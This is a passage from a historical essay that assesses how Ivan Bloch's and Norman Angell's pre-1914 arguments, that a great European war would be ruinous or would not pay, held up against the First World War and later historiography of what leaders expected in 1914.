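| Armies of millions break down under their own size and the loss of officers | Far larger forces served for years, though the Russian army disintegrated in 1917 | Mostly wrong |
| Sickness kills several times as many soldiers as weapons do | Weapons killed more in the main western armies | Wrong |
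| The war is long and turns on economic endurance | It lasted more than four years, and both sides tried to starve the other | Right |
| General bankruptcy follows if war lasts most of a year | Governments went on paying for the war | Wrong |
| Hunger undermines the home front | It did so in Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, but Britain and France fed themselves | Partly right |
| Russia can bear a war better than its neighbours | The Russian monarchy fell first, in March 1917 | Wrong |
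| Revolution breaks up the social order, even among the victors | The Russian, German, Austro-Hungarian and Ottoman monarchies fell, while Britain and France kept their political systems | Partly right |

Bloch's forecast was most accurate about tactics and least accurate about how much a state could endure. The second error matters because his claim that war had become impossible depended mostly on the collapse he expected to follow the stalemate. The prospect of a long, bloody deadlock is a strong reason not to start a war, but governments can keep fighting for as long as they can feed and pay their armies.

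Bloch was wrong about artillery because he assumed that gunners would fight within sight of the enemy. He thought that a hundred sharpshooters at 1,100 yards could silence a battery in about four minutes, and that opposing batteries would destroy each other early in a battle. During the war, gunners mostly fired from behind hills and woods at targets they could not see, while observers corrected their aim by telephone. This indirect fire kept the guns out of reach of riflemen, so artillery could keep inflicting casualties for years.

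It also helped to end the stalemate. Bloch had written about balloons, but he did not foresee military aeroplanes or tanks. Before the attack at Amiens in August 1918, Allied gunners had located many German batteries, partly from aerial photographs. Tanks went forward with the infantry, who advanced up to eight miles on the first day. Bloch also assumed that armies would depend on railways and horses for supplies. At Verdun in 1916, French lorries kept an army supplied along a single road when German fire had made the main railway unusable.

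Bloch's largest error was about what governments could do with a war economy. A country facing his 102 days without bread will starve at the end of the year if it eats normally until its grain runs out. If it rations from the beginning, it has about 28% less bread throughout the year, which is miserable but leaves people alive and working. Germany began to ration bread in January 1915. Hundreds of thousands of its civilians still died from the effects of hunger, but the state fought on for almost four more years.

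Much the same happened with money. Bloch expected governments to try forced loans and paper currency, which he thought would soon make matters worse. By 1916 Britain alone was spending about £5 million a day, more than he had estimated for the soldiers of all five powers. It raised taxes and borrowed from its own citizens and from the United States. Other governments relied more heavily on loans and on printing money. Much of the damage came as debt and inflation after the war, too late to stop the fighting.

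Bloch's forecast was right in general but wrong about Russia. He reasoned that because Russia exported four million tons of grain a year, a war that closed its ports would leave it with too much food. He also warned that wartime railways would struggle to carry food to the cities, but he did not expect this to trouble Russia much. In 1917 the country had grain, but Petrograd was short of bread, and protests over the shortage grew into the revolution that overthrew the tsar.

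*Science and the Great War*, written during the war, recalls Bloch's book and suggests that economic and financial pressure might have to decide the war if fighting could not. In the end, both fighting and economic pressure mattered. Farrugia considers military factors the most important cause of Germany's defeat and the collapse of support at home another major cause.

### From "ruinous" to "impossible"

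Everything in the table is a mechanism forecast, and even if every forecast were correct, whether anybody would start such a war would remain an open question. Bloch draws his conclusion about behaviour near the end of his conversation with Stead. He says that nations are spending £250 million a year preparing for a war that would be suicide to wage and "which cannot be waged at all, for no nation willingly commits suicide".

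That last clause is the argument from self-interest. "Willingly" implies that the nation knows it is committing suicide, so the clause presupposes that governments believe the forecast (premise 2). It also depends on seeing the nation as one person with one life to lose. In practice a few ministers decide, and they may care about things the rest of the nation would not die for, or may lose control of events. The statistics in Bloch's six volumes are mostly evidence that war would be suicidal and do little to show that governments avoid suicidal acts.

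The closing chapter of *Is War Now Impossible?* comes closest to providing such evidence. In it, Bloch reviews Europe's quarrels and argues that none was worth a great war. France had no ally for an offensive war to recover Alsace-Lorraine, and Germany could not think of attacking France. Neither Russia nor Austria-Hungary could gain enough from the Eastern question, the long dispute over the Balkans and the declining Ottoman Empire, to make up for a war that would draw in everyone else. He also thought it absurd to suppose that nations would try to exterminate each other to avenge "offences committed by individuals".

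The 1914 war began in the Balkans, with Austria-Hungary and Russia on opposite sides, after a Bosnian Serb shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand. Austria-Hungary wanted more than revenge, and no government set out to exterminate another nation. Still, Bloch had correctly foreseen that a Balkan war would draw in the other powers, and he had treated this as a reason why such a war would not start.

Stead reminded Bloch that in 1876 the British foreign secretary, Lord Derby, had been quite confident that Russia would not fight Turkey because its finances were so bad. Russia went to war the following year. Bloch replied that such precedents did not apply to a modern society built on credit. Dependence on credit may have been a good reason to expect the next war to turn out worse, but Derby had been wrong about whether a government would go to war when it seemed unable to afford it.

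When Stead remarked that nations do not always count the cost before going to war, Bloch agreed that they would seldom fight if they did. He gave the example of the American Civil War, saying that Washington could have bought the freedom of every enslaved person for £160 million, at £200 each, but the war cost £1 billion. The £160 million is much too low, because it covers only 800,000 people and the 1860 census counted nearly four million who were enslaved. Freeing them all at the same price would have cost about £800 million, so the war was still more expensive on his figures, but by a much smaller margin. The example also counts against his conclusion, since Americans fought the war anyway.

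Earlier in the conversation, Stead had asked whether Bloch's whole argument assumed that people would make war, and therefore that war was possible. Bloch conceded that nations could of course plunge themselves into a series of catastrophes, and said that "impossible, except at the price of suicide" might be a more accurate statement of his thesis. Herrmann (2016), in *The Great War*, opens an essay in Bloch's memory with this qualified version.

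Stead's own preface has no such qualification. He wrote that Bloch's title, *The Future of War*, was a mistake, because Bloch's thesis was that there was "no war to come". Great wars, in Stead's words, had become "a physical impossibility". He said he had taken the liberty of choosing a title that fitted the contents better. The translator, R. C. Long, later gave a different account, complaining that the English publishers had forced a contradictory and easily falsifiable title on Bloch. The book appeared again in 1900 under a neutral title, *Modern weapons and modern war*, but kept Stead's preface, including his explanation of the old title.

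Farrugia holds that Bloch's readers, not Bloch, concluded that war would disappear because of its cost. Bloch was more responsible for that conclusion than Farrugia allows. He wrote in his own chapters that losses might become so great "that war itself will be impossible". If Stead reported him at all faithfully, he also said that there would be no war in the future because war now clearly meant suicide. Stead simplified and advertised the argument, but he took the word "impossible" from Bloch.

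### Three meanings of "impossible"

Bloch and Stead used "impossible" for at least three claims, and the events of 1914–1918 affect each of them differently.

One claim is that states *cannot wage* a great war, because they could not assemble, command, feed or pay the armies. This is the most natural reading of Stead's phrase "physical impossibility" and of Bloch's doubt that a human brain could direct such masses of men. If true, it would be the most reassuring claim, since even reckless governments would be unable to wage a great war in Europe. The outbreak of war in August 1914 and the years of fighting that followed refuted it.

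Bloch's claim can also mean that states *cannot win* such a war. When Stead pressed him, Bloch said he meant that no modern state could expect to defeat its enemy on the battlefield and end the war, and that even a victor would see its resources destroyed and its society break up. Taken literally, this was wrong too. Germany asked for an armistice while its armies were retreating, and British and French society held together. But the First World War supports a weaker version of the claim, that no great power could win quickly or with losses it would have accepted beforehand. France, one of the victors, lost about 1.4 million soldiers.

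The claim that *no sane government can choose* such a war matters most for the argument from self-interest. The war strengthened this claim as a judgement about what governments should do, but it failed as a prediction because several governments took steps that they knew might bring on a general war. Saying that those governments were not sane does not defend the prediction if choosing war is itself the proof of insanity, because the claim is then true by definition and cannot be used to predict whether war is coming.

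The inequality from earlier shows why Bloch needed ruin to be practically certain. If *p*, the chance of ruin from going ahead, equals 1, the gain *G* drops out. As long as holding back leaves some chance of escaping ruin, the condition for restraint then reduces to *D* > −*h*, which means only that ruin is worse than holding back, and almost any government would accept that. If *p* is 0.6, the gain matters again, and so does the government's opinion of its own chances. The powers of 1914 were closer to this second case than to the certain ruin that "suicide" describes, since some of them came through the war with their states intact, and a government could hope to be one of these.

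The peace movement was more careful than Stead. Cooper writes that its members called war an anachronism and thought technology had made victory impossible, but never claimed that a particular war would not occur or that rational forces controlled national policy. She quotes the Austrian pacifist Alfred Fried, who wrote in 1915, "We saw the war coming". Fried had an obvious reason to say so once the war had started, but his claim is consistent with the effort he and others had put into preventing it.

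### Bloch's campaign for peace

Bloch did not think that peace was assured. In his preface he says it is obvious to everyone that modern war is ruinous, but that "this gives no sufficient guarantee that war will not break forth suddenly". He thought the question worth asking was when governments and peoples would recognise that war had become impracticable. He feared that they would first waste money on armaments for another twenty or forty years.

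Bloch told Stead that no statesman would mobilise before the harvest was in, and that a bad harvest meant there would be no war. A government that suddenly bought up grain, he said, might be preparing to fight. His forecast that governments would wait for the harvest was testable, and it was wrong by a few weeks. The powers mobilised in late July and early August 1914, and the French prime minister had to appeal to the women of France to finish bringing in the crops.

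Bloch thought governments had avoided finding out what a war would do. He knew of only one serious attempt, by a French minister named Burdeau, who appointed a committee of economists to study how the population would get its bread in wartime. The military authorities objected, and the inquiry stopped almost as soon as it began. Bloch compared rulers who regarded war as unavoidable to people who know they will die and prefer not to think about it.

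The Hague conference of 1899 gave him a chance to put this right. Tsar Nicholas II had called it to discuss peace and the limitation of armaments, and Farrugia says that Bloch's work helped persuade him to do so. Bloch went to The Hague and gave copies of his work to the delegates of the 26 participating states. He wanted the powers to appoint soldiers and economists to investigate whether war could still settle anything. He was sure they would conclude, as he had, that it could not, and that states would then have to find another way to resolve disputes. The conference set up a permanent court of arbitration, but states were free not to use it, and the delegates did not agree on a general limit to armaments.

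Bloch spent his last years trying to change minds, and in 1901 he debated with British officers in London. He had already predicted in *Is War Now Impossible?* that even if people generally accepted that war was unworkable, the officer class would delay disarmament by insisting that war was inevitable. In a 1901 article for *The Contemporary Review*, he wrote that his findings ran against the vested interests of the most powerful class in society. He had always expected this to prevent immediate reform, but he was surprised that members of that class also twisted the facts. He therefore appealed directly to the British public, a few months before he died in January 1902.

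## Norman Angell's claim that war does not pay, and those who inferred that it would not come

Bloch tried to show that a great war would destroy the states that fought it. Norman Angell (1910) argued instead in *The Great Illusion* that even the winner of such a war would gain nothing. Angell was the pen name of Ralph Norman Lane (1872–1967), who managed the continental edition of the *Daily Mail*. He had published a shorter version of the book as a pamphlet in 1909. According to McMaster University's *Sir Norman Angell, a Lifelong Proponent of Peace*, the book sold two million copies and appeared in twenty-five translations.

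Angell wrote during the naval race between Britain and Germany. The London newspapers and German admirals he quotes nearly all believed that a strong navy made a country rich, and that a victorious enemy could take its trade. Angell noticed that peace campaigners believed this too. They argued that war was cruel or wicked but conceded that it might be profitable, and he thought this was why practical people ignored them.

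### Why a conqueror would gain nothing

A medieval army could carry off gold and cattle. Angell argued that by 1910 the wealth of an industrial country consisted largely of shares, bonds and bank balances. These are promises, and they have value only while people expect them to be kept. A conqueror who seizes them destroys that expectation and most of their value. Because banks also hold claims on banks in other countries, the damage spreads to the conqueror's own country.

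His best-known example is a German army emptying the vaults of the Bank of England. The other British banks keep their reserves there, so depositors rush to withdraw their money and every bank stops paying. Bills payable in London, which merchants worldwide treat as good as gold, become worthless. Interest rates jump and share prices fall in Berlin as well, and German trade suffers badly because it has grown with the help of London credit. German financiers then press their government to respect British property. Each soldier's share of the loot would be a few sovereigns, while Germany would lose "a thousand" times what it gained (quoted in Ceadel 2015, *Angell, Ralph Norman*).

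An English accountant suggested to Angell that the Germans could put the British to forced labour and live on the proceeds. Angell replied that British companies made their profits because British people ate well, travelled by train and went to music halls. If the Germans stopped them from spending, the companies would have no dividends to pay. He admitted that an economist might object that the Germans would spend the money instead, but he thought international trade was too complicated for an army to redirect.

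Angell also used the example of Alsace-Lorraine, which Germany annexed after defeating France in 1870–71. A critic in the *Daily Mail* valued the province at $330 million. Angell answered that its inhabitants still owned its farms and factories. It paid about $5.6 million a year to the imperial treasury, the same amount per head as Prussia. In his phrase, Germany had multiplied its wealth by *x* and then had to divide by *x*, because it had also acquired the owners. He said Londoners would be no richer if the City of London annexed the county of Hertford.

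This example shows that Germany did not exploit Alsace-Lorraine, but not that it was unable to. The German government regarded the inhabitants as Germans and chose to tax them like other Germans.

Angell's other evidence came from the bond market. The table gives the prices he quoted, with the yearly return that each price implies.

| Government bond | Price | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium, 3% | 96 | 3.1% |
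| Germany, 3% | 82 | 3.7% |
| Norway, 3.5% | 102 | 3.4% |
| Russia, 3.5% | 81 | 4.3% |

Investors wanted a higher return for lending to Germany than to Belgium, which could not have resisted a German invasion for long. Angell concluded that they regarded the wealth of weak states as safe because they knew nobody could confiscate it. But the price of a government's bonds mainly reflects how much it borrows and how reliably it repays, and Angell conceded that small states gained from spending less on armaments. Bond prices are good evidence that a country can have sound credit without military power, but little evidence of what an occupying army could take.

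Angell's case for restraint depended on *G*, the gain from success in the inequality given earlier, rather than on ruin, as Bloch's did. The actor that put its chance of ruin at only 2% went ahead because of what it stood to gain. If *G* is zero, that actor gives up nothing by holding back, so even a small chance of ruin is enough to deter it, and Angell didn't need to show that ruin was likely.

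The same actor still goes ahead with *G* at zero if its fear of falling under a rival's power puts *h* at −20. Angell answered this too, arguing that a conqueror who can take nothing is not much to fear, but the argument caused him trouble later.

### What Angell predicted

In May 1915 the *New York Times* wrote that Angell had tried to prove that modern economic conditions made war impossible, and that events had shown he was wrong. Angell replied two days later that he had never written any such book. Wyne (2014) quotes the exchange in *Disillusioned by the Great Illusion*.

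Angell's own texts support him. In his preface of October 1913, he wrote that his argument "is not that war is impossible, but that it is futile". In *Peace Theories and the Balkan War* (1912), he told his critics that "it is not the likelihood of war which is the illusion, but its benefits". In March 1913 he wrote to a newspaper that he considered war between Britain and Germany "extremely likely". The misreading has lasted. *The Case for Norman*, a much later essay that admires him, gives his thesis as the claim that interdependence had made renewed conflict "a thing of the past", and the World Peace Foundation's *The Great Illusion 114 Years On* is still correcting that misreading.

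Angell could think war both futile and likely because he did not assume that governments knew it was futile. One of his chapter summaries reads: "Not the facts, but men's belief about facts, shapes their conduct". He thought almost everybody in European politics believed that conquest paid and would act on that belief until persuaded otherwise. He therefore denied premise 2 of the argument from self-interest, at least for the governments of his day. He predicted that war would become less likely if people came to understand that it did not pay.

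His supporters acted on this prediction. The industrialist Sir Richard Garton set up a foundation to promote Angell's ideas, with help from the former prime minister Arthur Balfour and Viscount Esher, a member of the Committee of Imperial Defence. Ceadel says some British conservatives hoped the Germans building a fleet would take notice. According to Pedersen (2011), in *Review of Martin Ceadel, Living the Great Illusion*, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace spent about $36,000 on cheap foreign editions and in 1913 sent 2,000 copies of the German translation to university professors. There would have been little reason for these efforts if Germany's leaders had already accepted the argument.

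The conditional prediction is hard to test, though. In October 1912, Bulgaria, Serbia, Greece and Montenegro attacked the Ottoman Empire, starting the First Balkan War. Angell wrote that the war would not have happened if the Turks had understood that conquest was economically futile. He may have been right, but if every war is proof that somebody failed to understand this, no war can count against the theory. A fair test would need independent evidence of what each government believed before it fought.

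Angell also bears some responsibility for the way people read him. Wyne quotes Angell's biographer Martin Ceadel, who blames the "loose and alarmist language" in which Angell expressed his main idea. The historian James Joll summarised *The Great Illusion* as saying that war would be so costly that nobody could hope to gain by starting one. That is a claim about the consequences of war, but a hurried reader could easily take it for a forecast of peace. Angell even reproduced a claim about how states behave, with apparent approval, in the book itself. A French writer on finance had said that economic ties were certainly one of the main reasons France and Germany had recently not gone to war over Morocco.

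Two remarks attributed to Angell would be more damaging. Wyne repeats a report that Angell announced in 1914 that there would never be another war between European powers. This would contradict Angell's letter of the year before, and it is weak evidence without its original context. He is also supposed to have said, a few months before the war, that any war that came would be much less ferocious than those of the past. If he said it, he was badly wrong about what a war would be like, which is a different mistake from denying that one would happen.

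Ceadel's most serious criticism is that Angell contradicted himself about defence. If conquerors gain nothing from territory, a country loses nothing of substance by giving it up and has little reason to pay for an army. In *The founding text of International Relations?* (2010), Ceadel calls the claim about giving up territory implausible and points out that it was inconsistent with Angell's opposition to cuts in arms spending. Angell had promised his conservative backers that he would not reduce the defence budget "by a single sovereign" until all sides had accepted his thesis. His policy advice also changed from one edition to the next. A government could therefore have accepted all of the book's economics and still not known whether to disarm.

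### Mahan and Churchill object

Alfred Thayer Mahan, an American admiral whose books on sea power had influenced navies around the world, replied to Angell in the *North American Review* in 1912. He wrote that nations did not believe war was profitable in itself, and that self-interest alone did not govern the world, because nations also fought out of ambition or anger at injustice. This is a good objection to any forecast of peace based on economics, since proving that a war will not be profitable does little to deter a government that is fighting for something else.

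Mahan also disputed the economics. In a passage that Angell reprinted at the front of a sequel, *The Fruits of Victory* (1921), Mahan rejected as illusory the claim that a nation gains nothing financially from a larger territory. He added that European states now armed themselves largely to secure the biggest possible share of the world's undeveloped regions. That sounds very much like a profit motive, but states can have several motives at once, so Mahan did not quite contradict himself. He did give Angell some reason to think that belief in profitable conquest was still influential.

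Half of *The Great Illusion* is about motives other than money. Angell argued that conquest could no longer impose a nation's morals or institutions on another people. Germany could not make Canada German by capturing it, and the great moral disputes of the time divided people within each country. This was a sensible reply to anyone who wanted to fight for an ideal, but it did not answer governments that wanted security or standing. Angell complained that "national honour" was so vague that a government could treat the same incident as harmless or as a reason for war, but this vagueness also meant that governments could always find a reason to fight.

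In a 1912 speech at Sheffield about the Balkan War, Winston Churchill, then First Lord of the Admiralty, mocked people "who profess to know that the danger of war has become an illusion". This misdescribed Angell. But Churchill also said that the war had broken out despite everything rulers and diplomats could do, that the "money power" had worked steadily to prevent it, and that the people who fought knew their own history and wrongs. If he was right, neither the opposition of finance nor a better-informed public was enough to keep the peace. *The Review of Reviews*, the magazine founded by Bloch's promoter W. T. Stead, quoted Churchill with approval in an article called "The Débâcle of Norman Angell".

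Angell answered that the Balkans lay outside the main course of European economic development and had not formed the ties that softened old hatreds elsewhere. That was a reasonable defence of a theory about industrial countries. But Austria-Hungary and Russia were rivals in the Balkans, and each had an ally among the industrial powers. Even if Britain and Germany had no good economic reason to attack each other, they could still end up at war because of Serbia.

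### "It will never come"

Other writers did say that there would be no war. One was David Starr Jordan, an American biologist, the first president of Stanford University and a prominent peace campaigner. In *War and Waste* (1913), he asked what to say about the great European war that was always threatening and never arrived. He answered, "We shall say that it will never come", and added that it was, humanly speaking, impossible.

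Jordan then qualified this, saying that war was physically possible and that "some half-crazed archduke" or harassed minister might half-knowingly set it off. He also wrote that neither Russia nor Austria could be trusted to keep the peace even in its own interest. These exceptions cover much of what happened in 1914, although the archduke was the victim and did not start the war. Jordan nevertheless dismissed them with the words "accident aside", as if an accident were too unlikely to affect the forecast, and did not estimate how likely one was.

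Jordan was confident mainly because war would be so expensive. He reproduced a table by Charles Richet, a professor at the University of Paris, who estimated that a general war would put 21.2 million men in the field and cost about $50 million a day. Jordan noted that all the banks and vaults of Europe held only seven or eight billion dollars in coin and bullion, enough for about five months at that rate. He also reported that German and Austrian banks could not get short loans in New York even at 8% interest. "The bankers will not find the money for such a fight," he wrote. He thought the "masters" of credit had something to gain from war but far more to lose, so they would never give the signal for it.

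The comparison with the stock of gold is misleading. A government at war pays soldiers and factories mostly at home, then gets much of the money back through taxes and loans and spends it again. The more important limit is how much food, steel and labour it can obtain.

Critics of capitalism shared Jordan's belief in the power of the bankers. The anarchist Peter Kropotkin wrote in *Wars and Capitalism* that the great financial houses dictated all important political matters, and that everyone in politics asked what Baron Rothschild would say. But Kropotkin drew a darker conclusion, because he thought competition for markets caused modern wars. Even if bankers controlled governments, anyone forecasting peace would still have to show that the bankers wanted it.

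H. N. Brailsford, a British socialist journalist who had praised Angell's book, had a different reason for optimism. In *The War of Steel and Gold*, published a few months before the war, he wrote that "there will be no more wars among the six Great Powers". He believed that the powers now competed for places to invest their capital, mostly outside Europe, and that the frontiers of Europe's national states were virtually final. Like Angell, he thought that nothing in Europe was worth fighting for any longer. He made an exception for the Balkans and perhaps the edges of the Austrian and Russian empires. The war began in the Balkans, and within a week five of his six powers were fighting.

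Jordan also put some of his trust in ordinary people. He thought that the good citizen was less willing than two generations earlier to go on a "fool's errand" to some distant port. Many socialists hoped for active resistance. Their international congresses had repeatedly promised to oppose war, and some leaders had proposed a general strike to stop one. The Spectator (1914), reviewing *War and Waste* that March, doubted that war depended so much on professional soldiers and their commanders. It answered Jordan's motto that there is no war where there are no soldiers by pointing out that armed farmers had formed one side in the recent war in South Africa.

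### Bankers and workers in the July crisis

In London, at least, the bankers did want peace. David Lloyd George, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, recalled in his memoirs that the Governor of the Bank of England had told him the City was totally opposed to British intervention. Lord Rothschild tried to persuade *The Times* to soften its support for entering the war. Angell campaigned energetically for British neutrality for eight days, until Britain declared war. Jordan had judged the bankers' interests fairly well but wrongly assumed that ministers needed their permission.

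The workers offered less resistance than the bankers. The leaders of the Socialist International met in Brussels at the end of July and agreed to bring forward a congress, which never took place. On 4 August the German Social Democrats, the largest socialist party in Europe, voted in parliament to fund the war. Many of them had come to see it as a defence against tsarist Russia. The French government had a list of radicals to arrest if they obstructed mobilisation, but decided not to use it because there was so little obstruction. Jordan and the socialists had expected workers to refuse to attack foreigners, but by August workers in several countries believed their own country was under attack.

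### The financial crisis of 1914

Angell's account of the credit system was largely correct. After Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia on 23 July, banks in London called in loans and hoarded gold. Foreign merchants could no longer send London the money they owed, which endangered the firms there that had guaranteed about £350 million of their bills. The Bank of England raised its interest rate from 3% to 10% in three days. The London and New York stock exchanges closed on 31 July, London's for five months and New York's for four.

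This was close to the crisis Angell had described, but the prospect of war caused it before any army had looted a bank. He had expected financiers in such a crisis to force their government to change course, but governments rescued the financiers and went on with the war.

Britain kept its banks closed until 7 August, allowed people to postpone paying their debts, and printed new £1 and ten-shilling notes to replace gold coins. The government then promised to cover any losses the Bank of England made by buying bills that nobody else would take. By 8 August the Bank's interest rate was back to 5%. Germany, France and Russia stopped exchanging their banknotes for gold. Credit did depend on confidence, as Angell said, but a state could supply much of that confidence by changing the law and guaranteeing debts.

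The war also cost far more than Jordan had thought Europe could pay. In 1919 the economist Ernest Bogart put the direct cost to all the belligerents at about $186 billion, or some $119 million a day. The daily figure is more than twice Richet's estimate, though steep wartime inflation accounts for part of the difference. Jordan had correctly predicted that a general war would be enormously expensive, but he was wrong to think that the expense would prevent it.

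### Whether conquest can pay

Belgium was the hardest test of Angell's claim about confiscation. He had written that every financier in Europe knew Germany would have to leave Belgium's wealth alone if it conquered the country. In 1914 Germany occupied nearly all of Belgium. It imposed a levy of 40 million francs a month, which it later raised to 60 million. It also took raw materials and machinery and deported around 120,000 workers.

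Angell thought that a conqueror must either leave the economy alone or destroy the profits that had attracted him. He overlooked how well heavy taxation can work when there are soldiers to enforce it. Unlike the German investors in his examples, an occupier at war also wants coal, steel and labour, and can use them even if the local companies stop paying dividends.

In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman found that a sufficiently ruthless conqueror can extract a great deal from an industrial society. His cases included both German occupations of Belgium, the Nazi occupation of France and Soviet rule in eastern Europe. Modern societies have more to take, and their railways and centralised administrations help an occupier to control them. During the Second World War, France handed over about a third of its national income to Germany in some years.

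Liberman's evidence refutes Angell's claim that a conqueror cannot seize industrial wealth, but it does not show that starting a war is profitable, because an aggressor also has to pay for the war and may lose it. Germany took a lot from Belgium after 1914, but the invasion helped bring Britain into the war, and the levy covered only a tiny fraction of what Germany spent on fighting. Angell was right that the First World War would not pay, but his general rule was too strong. A government that expected a quick, cheap victory could reasonably have rejected it.

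Angell also misjudged the peace settlement. The Treaty of Versailles allowed the Allies to keep German private property in their territories, and the victors' policies damaged Germany's economy so badly that Britain and France suffered too. In *The Fruits of Victory*, Angell admitted that he had not expected this from any European conqueror, "least of all Allied conquerors", because he had believed that "elementary considerations of self-interest" would stop them. He thought events had confirmed his conclusion that such a policy would be futile, "though not the expectation" that the victors would leave the enemy's economy alone. He had spent years denying that he had inferred peace from the futility of war, but he had expected a moderate treaty because a harsh one would be futile.

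## Whether the people deciding believed the danger

Angell thought governments went to war because they did not understand how little they would gain. If the leaders of 1914 also failed to see what a great war would destroy, premise 2 of the argument from self-interest was false, and the outbreak of war is weak evidence about how people behave when they expect ruin. The leaders would then have been underrating ruin, which means going ahead because one thinks a catastrophe less likely or less severe than it is. Historians have tried to establish how much they foresaw, mostly by asking how long they expected the war to last.

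### The short war and the cult of the offensive

In the older account, almost nobody in power expected more than a few months of fighting. Michael Howard gave a careful version of it in *Europe 1914* (1990, republished by HistoryNet). He wrote that no responsible statesman looked forward to a "fresh, jolly little war", but that governments took the risk only because they assumed the war would be fairly short, probably six months at most. Count Alfred von Schlieffen, a former chief of the German general staff, had argued in 1909 that no state could afford a war of attrition with armies of millions. Howard names one exception, Lord Kitchener, who became Britain's war minister in August 1914 and, as far as Howard knew, had never seriously studied the question.

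Political scientists built a theory on this account. In *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War* (1984), Stephen Van Evera argued that Europe's armies glorified attack and that civilians came to share their belief in it, although modern weapons favoured the defender. He thought the belief was dangerous because governments that hold it expect conquest to be easy, see their neighbours as threatening, want to use a temporary military lead before it disappears, and have more reason to keep their plans secret.

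In *The Ideology of the Offensive* (1984), Jack Snyder studied France, Germany and Russia and traced much of the belief to the interests of armies as organisations. French officers, for example, wanted to keep a standing army of long-serving soldiers, so they had a reason to favour a style of attack that reservists could not carry out. Snyder also thought planners tend to believe that what they need to do is possible. Germany could beat France and Russia together only if it beat France quickly, and German planners persuaded themselves that it could.

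A leader who overrated attack could still accept everything Bloch had written about long wars. Suppose a minister thinks that a long war would bring ruin 40% of the time and that a quick campaign has an even chance of success. The chance of ruin is then 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. In the earlier example, the actor held back at any figure above about 9%, so this minister holds back too. If the generals convince him that the quick campaign will succeed 80% of the time, the chance of ruin falls to 8%, and he goes ahead without changing his mind about long wars.

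### What German leaders expected

In the 1990s the German historian Stig Förster disputed the older account, arguing that for decades senior officers of the German general staff had not believed the next war would be short. The elder Moltke, who had defeated France in 1870–71, told the German parliament in 1890 that the next war might last seven years or even thirty. His nephew, the younger Moltke, was chief of staff in 1914 and planned for the possibility of a long war. He decided not to invade the Netherlands, so that Germany could use the neutral Dutch ports as a "wind pipe" for supplies from overseas if the war dragged on.

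Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, went further. He concluded that German leaders provoked the war "with eyes wide open" to dominate the continent, knowing it would almost certainly be long and bloody. In his view, they had no bold blueprint for a quick victory. Lieber was writing against defensive realism, a group of theories in which states mainly want security and often stumble into war through fear and misjudgement. These theories drew many of their ideas from 1914, so they would lose their most important example if Germany had wanted to rule Europe and had understood what the war would be like.

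Snyder replied in the same journal, *International Security*, in 2008, and denied that the newer research had overturned defensive realism. He argued that German leaders could know their plan was a gamble and still choose it, because their army was biased towards attack and they feared the growth of Russian power. This is reasonable, and Förster's own explanation is fairly close to it. He thinks German officers were ready to risk war partly to protect "their elevated position in German society", which depended on their claim to be able to win. But Snyder's reply gives up the simple story in which the generals expected an easy victory.

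The revision now extends well beyond Germany. *Imagined War* (Morgan-Owen, 2025) reviews recent work on all the main powers and finds no consensus among their leaders that the war would be short. The French general Ferdinand Foch was famous for preaching attack, but he also wrote that modern wars would absorb all of a nation's resources. Joseph Joffre, who commanded the French army in 1914, meant his first offensives to pin down German troops while Russia attacked from the east, and did not expect them to decide the war. Russian planners thought both Russia and Germany could sustain a long war. Others were more optimistic, including some in France and Russia who thought British sea power would defeat Germany within four months.

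Britain seems to have prepared for years of fighting. The government began to raise new armies that could not be ready until well into 1915, with remarkably little political opposition. In August 1914 the Admiralty ordered warships that could not enter service before the middle of 1915. Morgan-Owen traces the idea that the war would be "over by Christmas" to a reproach aimed at men who had not yet enlisted. However, most of these measures came after Britain declared war, so they are good evidence of what ministers believed once they were committed, but weaker evidence of what they believed while they could still stay out.

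It now seems clear that Europe's soldiers had considered a long war, but much less clear how likely they thought one was. Lieber argues that German leaders regarded it as almost certain, whereas Morgan-Owen says they regarded it as entirely possible and perhaps likely. The lack of industrial preparation is ambiguous evidence. Every major army ran short of shells within months, as one would expect if its leaders had counted on a short war, but they might also have neglected to prepare for a long one because they saw no way of winning it. Morgan-Owen describes German planners as anxious to avoid thinking about the social and political consequences of a war they could not win quickly.

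Premise 2 also concerns the people who decide, and in Germany, Britain and France these were mostly civilians. A staff officer's confidential memorandum is only indirect evidence of what a chancellor or prime minister believed. Morgan-Owen argues from the despair of many leading politicians that few of them expected a swift victory, and some openly predicted disaster. But a leader could foresee three terrible years of war and still expect his country to survive them, as Britain and France did. According to Howard, the statesmen who declared war all thought they had a better than even chance of winning.

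The countries that joined later had better information. The Ottoman Empire entered the war in the autumn of 1914, Italy and Bulgaria in 1915, and Romania in August 1916, during the battles of Verdun and the Somme. Italian officials investigated public opinion in February 1915 and found an overwhelming lack of enthusiasm. These governments could see the effects of trenches and machine guns in the fighting and did not have to rely on Bloch's predictions. They may still have underrated their own danger, but ignorance of what modern war was like cannot explain their decisions.

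### How soldiers answered Bloch

Soldiers had also had more than a decade to think about Bloch's thesis. It was widely known, and military journals discussed it at length. In *Men against Fire* (1984), Howard showed that the professionals of 1914 understood the power of modern weapons quite well. They had tested them in controlled experiments and seen them used in South Africa and Manchuria. Most concluded that infantry would have to advance in open formation, use all available cover and rely on heavy artillery support. They also concluded that the men would still have to charge across open ground at some point, and that a great many of them would die.

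The Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 seemed to show that infantry attacks on fortified positions could succeed. At Port Arthur, Japanese infantry attacked trenches, wire and machine guns. Their army lost nearly 60,000 men killed and wounded, but it took the fortress, and Japan won the war. European observers credited the victory partly to Japanese skill and partly to the soldiers' contempt for death. General Sir Ian Hamilton, who had accompanied the Japanese army, wrote in 1910 that Bloch's account of zones of fire that no living thing could cross was "trash". He thought war was the triumph "of one will over another weaker will".

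Tim Travers found the same pattern in *Technology, Tactics, and Morale* (1979), his study of Bloch, the Boer War and British military theory. Many British officers granted that firepower had grown enormously and concluded that armies needed to train men with more discipline, courage and offensive spirit, who would keep advancing against it. Bloch had hoped his figures would persuade armies to give up the attack, but many of his readers used much the same figures to explain why they had to prepare for it more thoroughly. Michael Welch also discussed Bloch's reception in Britain in an article for the centenary of *Is War Now Impossible?*.

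These officers accepted that the danger was real but rejected Bloch's conclusion because they thought they had a remedy. In terms of the inequality, they kept his estimate of *D*, the loss from ruin, but lowered *p*, the chance that it would happen. This response is easy to mistake for full belief, because an officer could agree with Bloch about the range of a rifle, the cost of a war and the fragility of credit, and still plan an offensive.

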